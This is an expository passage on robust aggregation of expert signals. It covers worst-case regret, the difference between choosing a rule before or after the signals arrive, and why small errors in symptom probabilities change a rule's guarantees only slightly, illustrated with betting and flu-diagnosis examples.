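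Asking experts to predict each other's recommendations doesn't always help. The 2023 paper *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* studies two experts with conditionally independent evidence who each recommend one of two actions. Following them when they agree and tossing a coin when they don't has a worst-case regret of 0.25. No randomised rule has a lower worst-case regret, even if each expert also predicts what the other will recommend.

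### Choosing the rule before or after hearing the signals

The medical guarantees assume that the agency picks a rule before Nature picks one correlation for all patients. Levy and Razin's listener instead hears the forecasts first and then considers the worst correlation for those particular forecasts, which can lead to a different decision.

A bet that wins 3 on yes and loses 7 on no is worth taking when the probability of yes is above 70%. With the two sources that are each right 75% of the time, a person who bets whenever the first source reports yes gains 0.25 on average, whatever the correlation between the sources.

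Now suppose the person waits for both sources, and both say yes. This might happen only 50% of the time when the true answer is yes, and as much as 25% of the time when it is no. The chance of yes could therefore be as low as two thirds, so a cautious person declines the bet. After a split verdict the chance could be close to zero, so the person declines again. A cautious person who waits therefore never bets, although a yes from either source alone would have been enough.

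The correlation that makes two yes signals weaker evidence also makes disagreement conclusive, because under it the sources disagree only when the answer is yes. Following the first source brings a gain when the sources disagree, which makes up for the losses when both say yes. The person who waits assumes a different worst-case correlation after each combination of signals, although no single correlation could produce all of these worst cases.

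de Oliveira and colleagues think that choosing in advance is more natural for guidelines that cover a whole population, and that choosing afterwards may suit a person with one specific problem whose signals have already arrived. A doctor following the best guideline may therefore have a patient for whom the guideline looks too risky.

### Why small errors do little damage

Some worst-case auctions lose much of their guarantee when bidders' values differ slightly from what the seller assumed, because the bidders then change their reports. A rule that combines symptoms avoids this problem because the symptoms don't change with the rule. For any fixed rule, the expected payoff is a sum of payoffs weighted by the probabilities of the signals in each state, so a small change in those probabilities changes the total only slightly.

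If 51% of flu patients cough instead of 50%, the gain from treating everyone who coughs falls from 8.5 to 8.4 per patient. A larger error could make fever the better symptom to use, but both rules yield the same gain at the point where the agency should switch, so the best guarantee doesn't jump there either.
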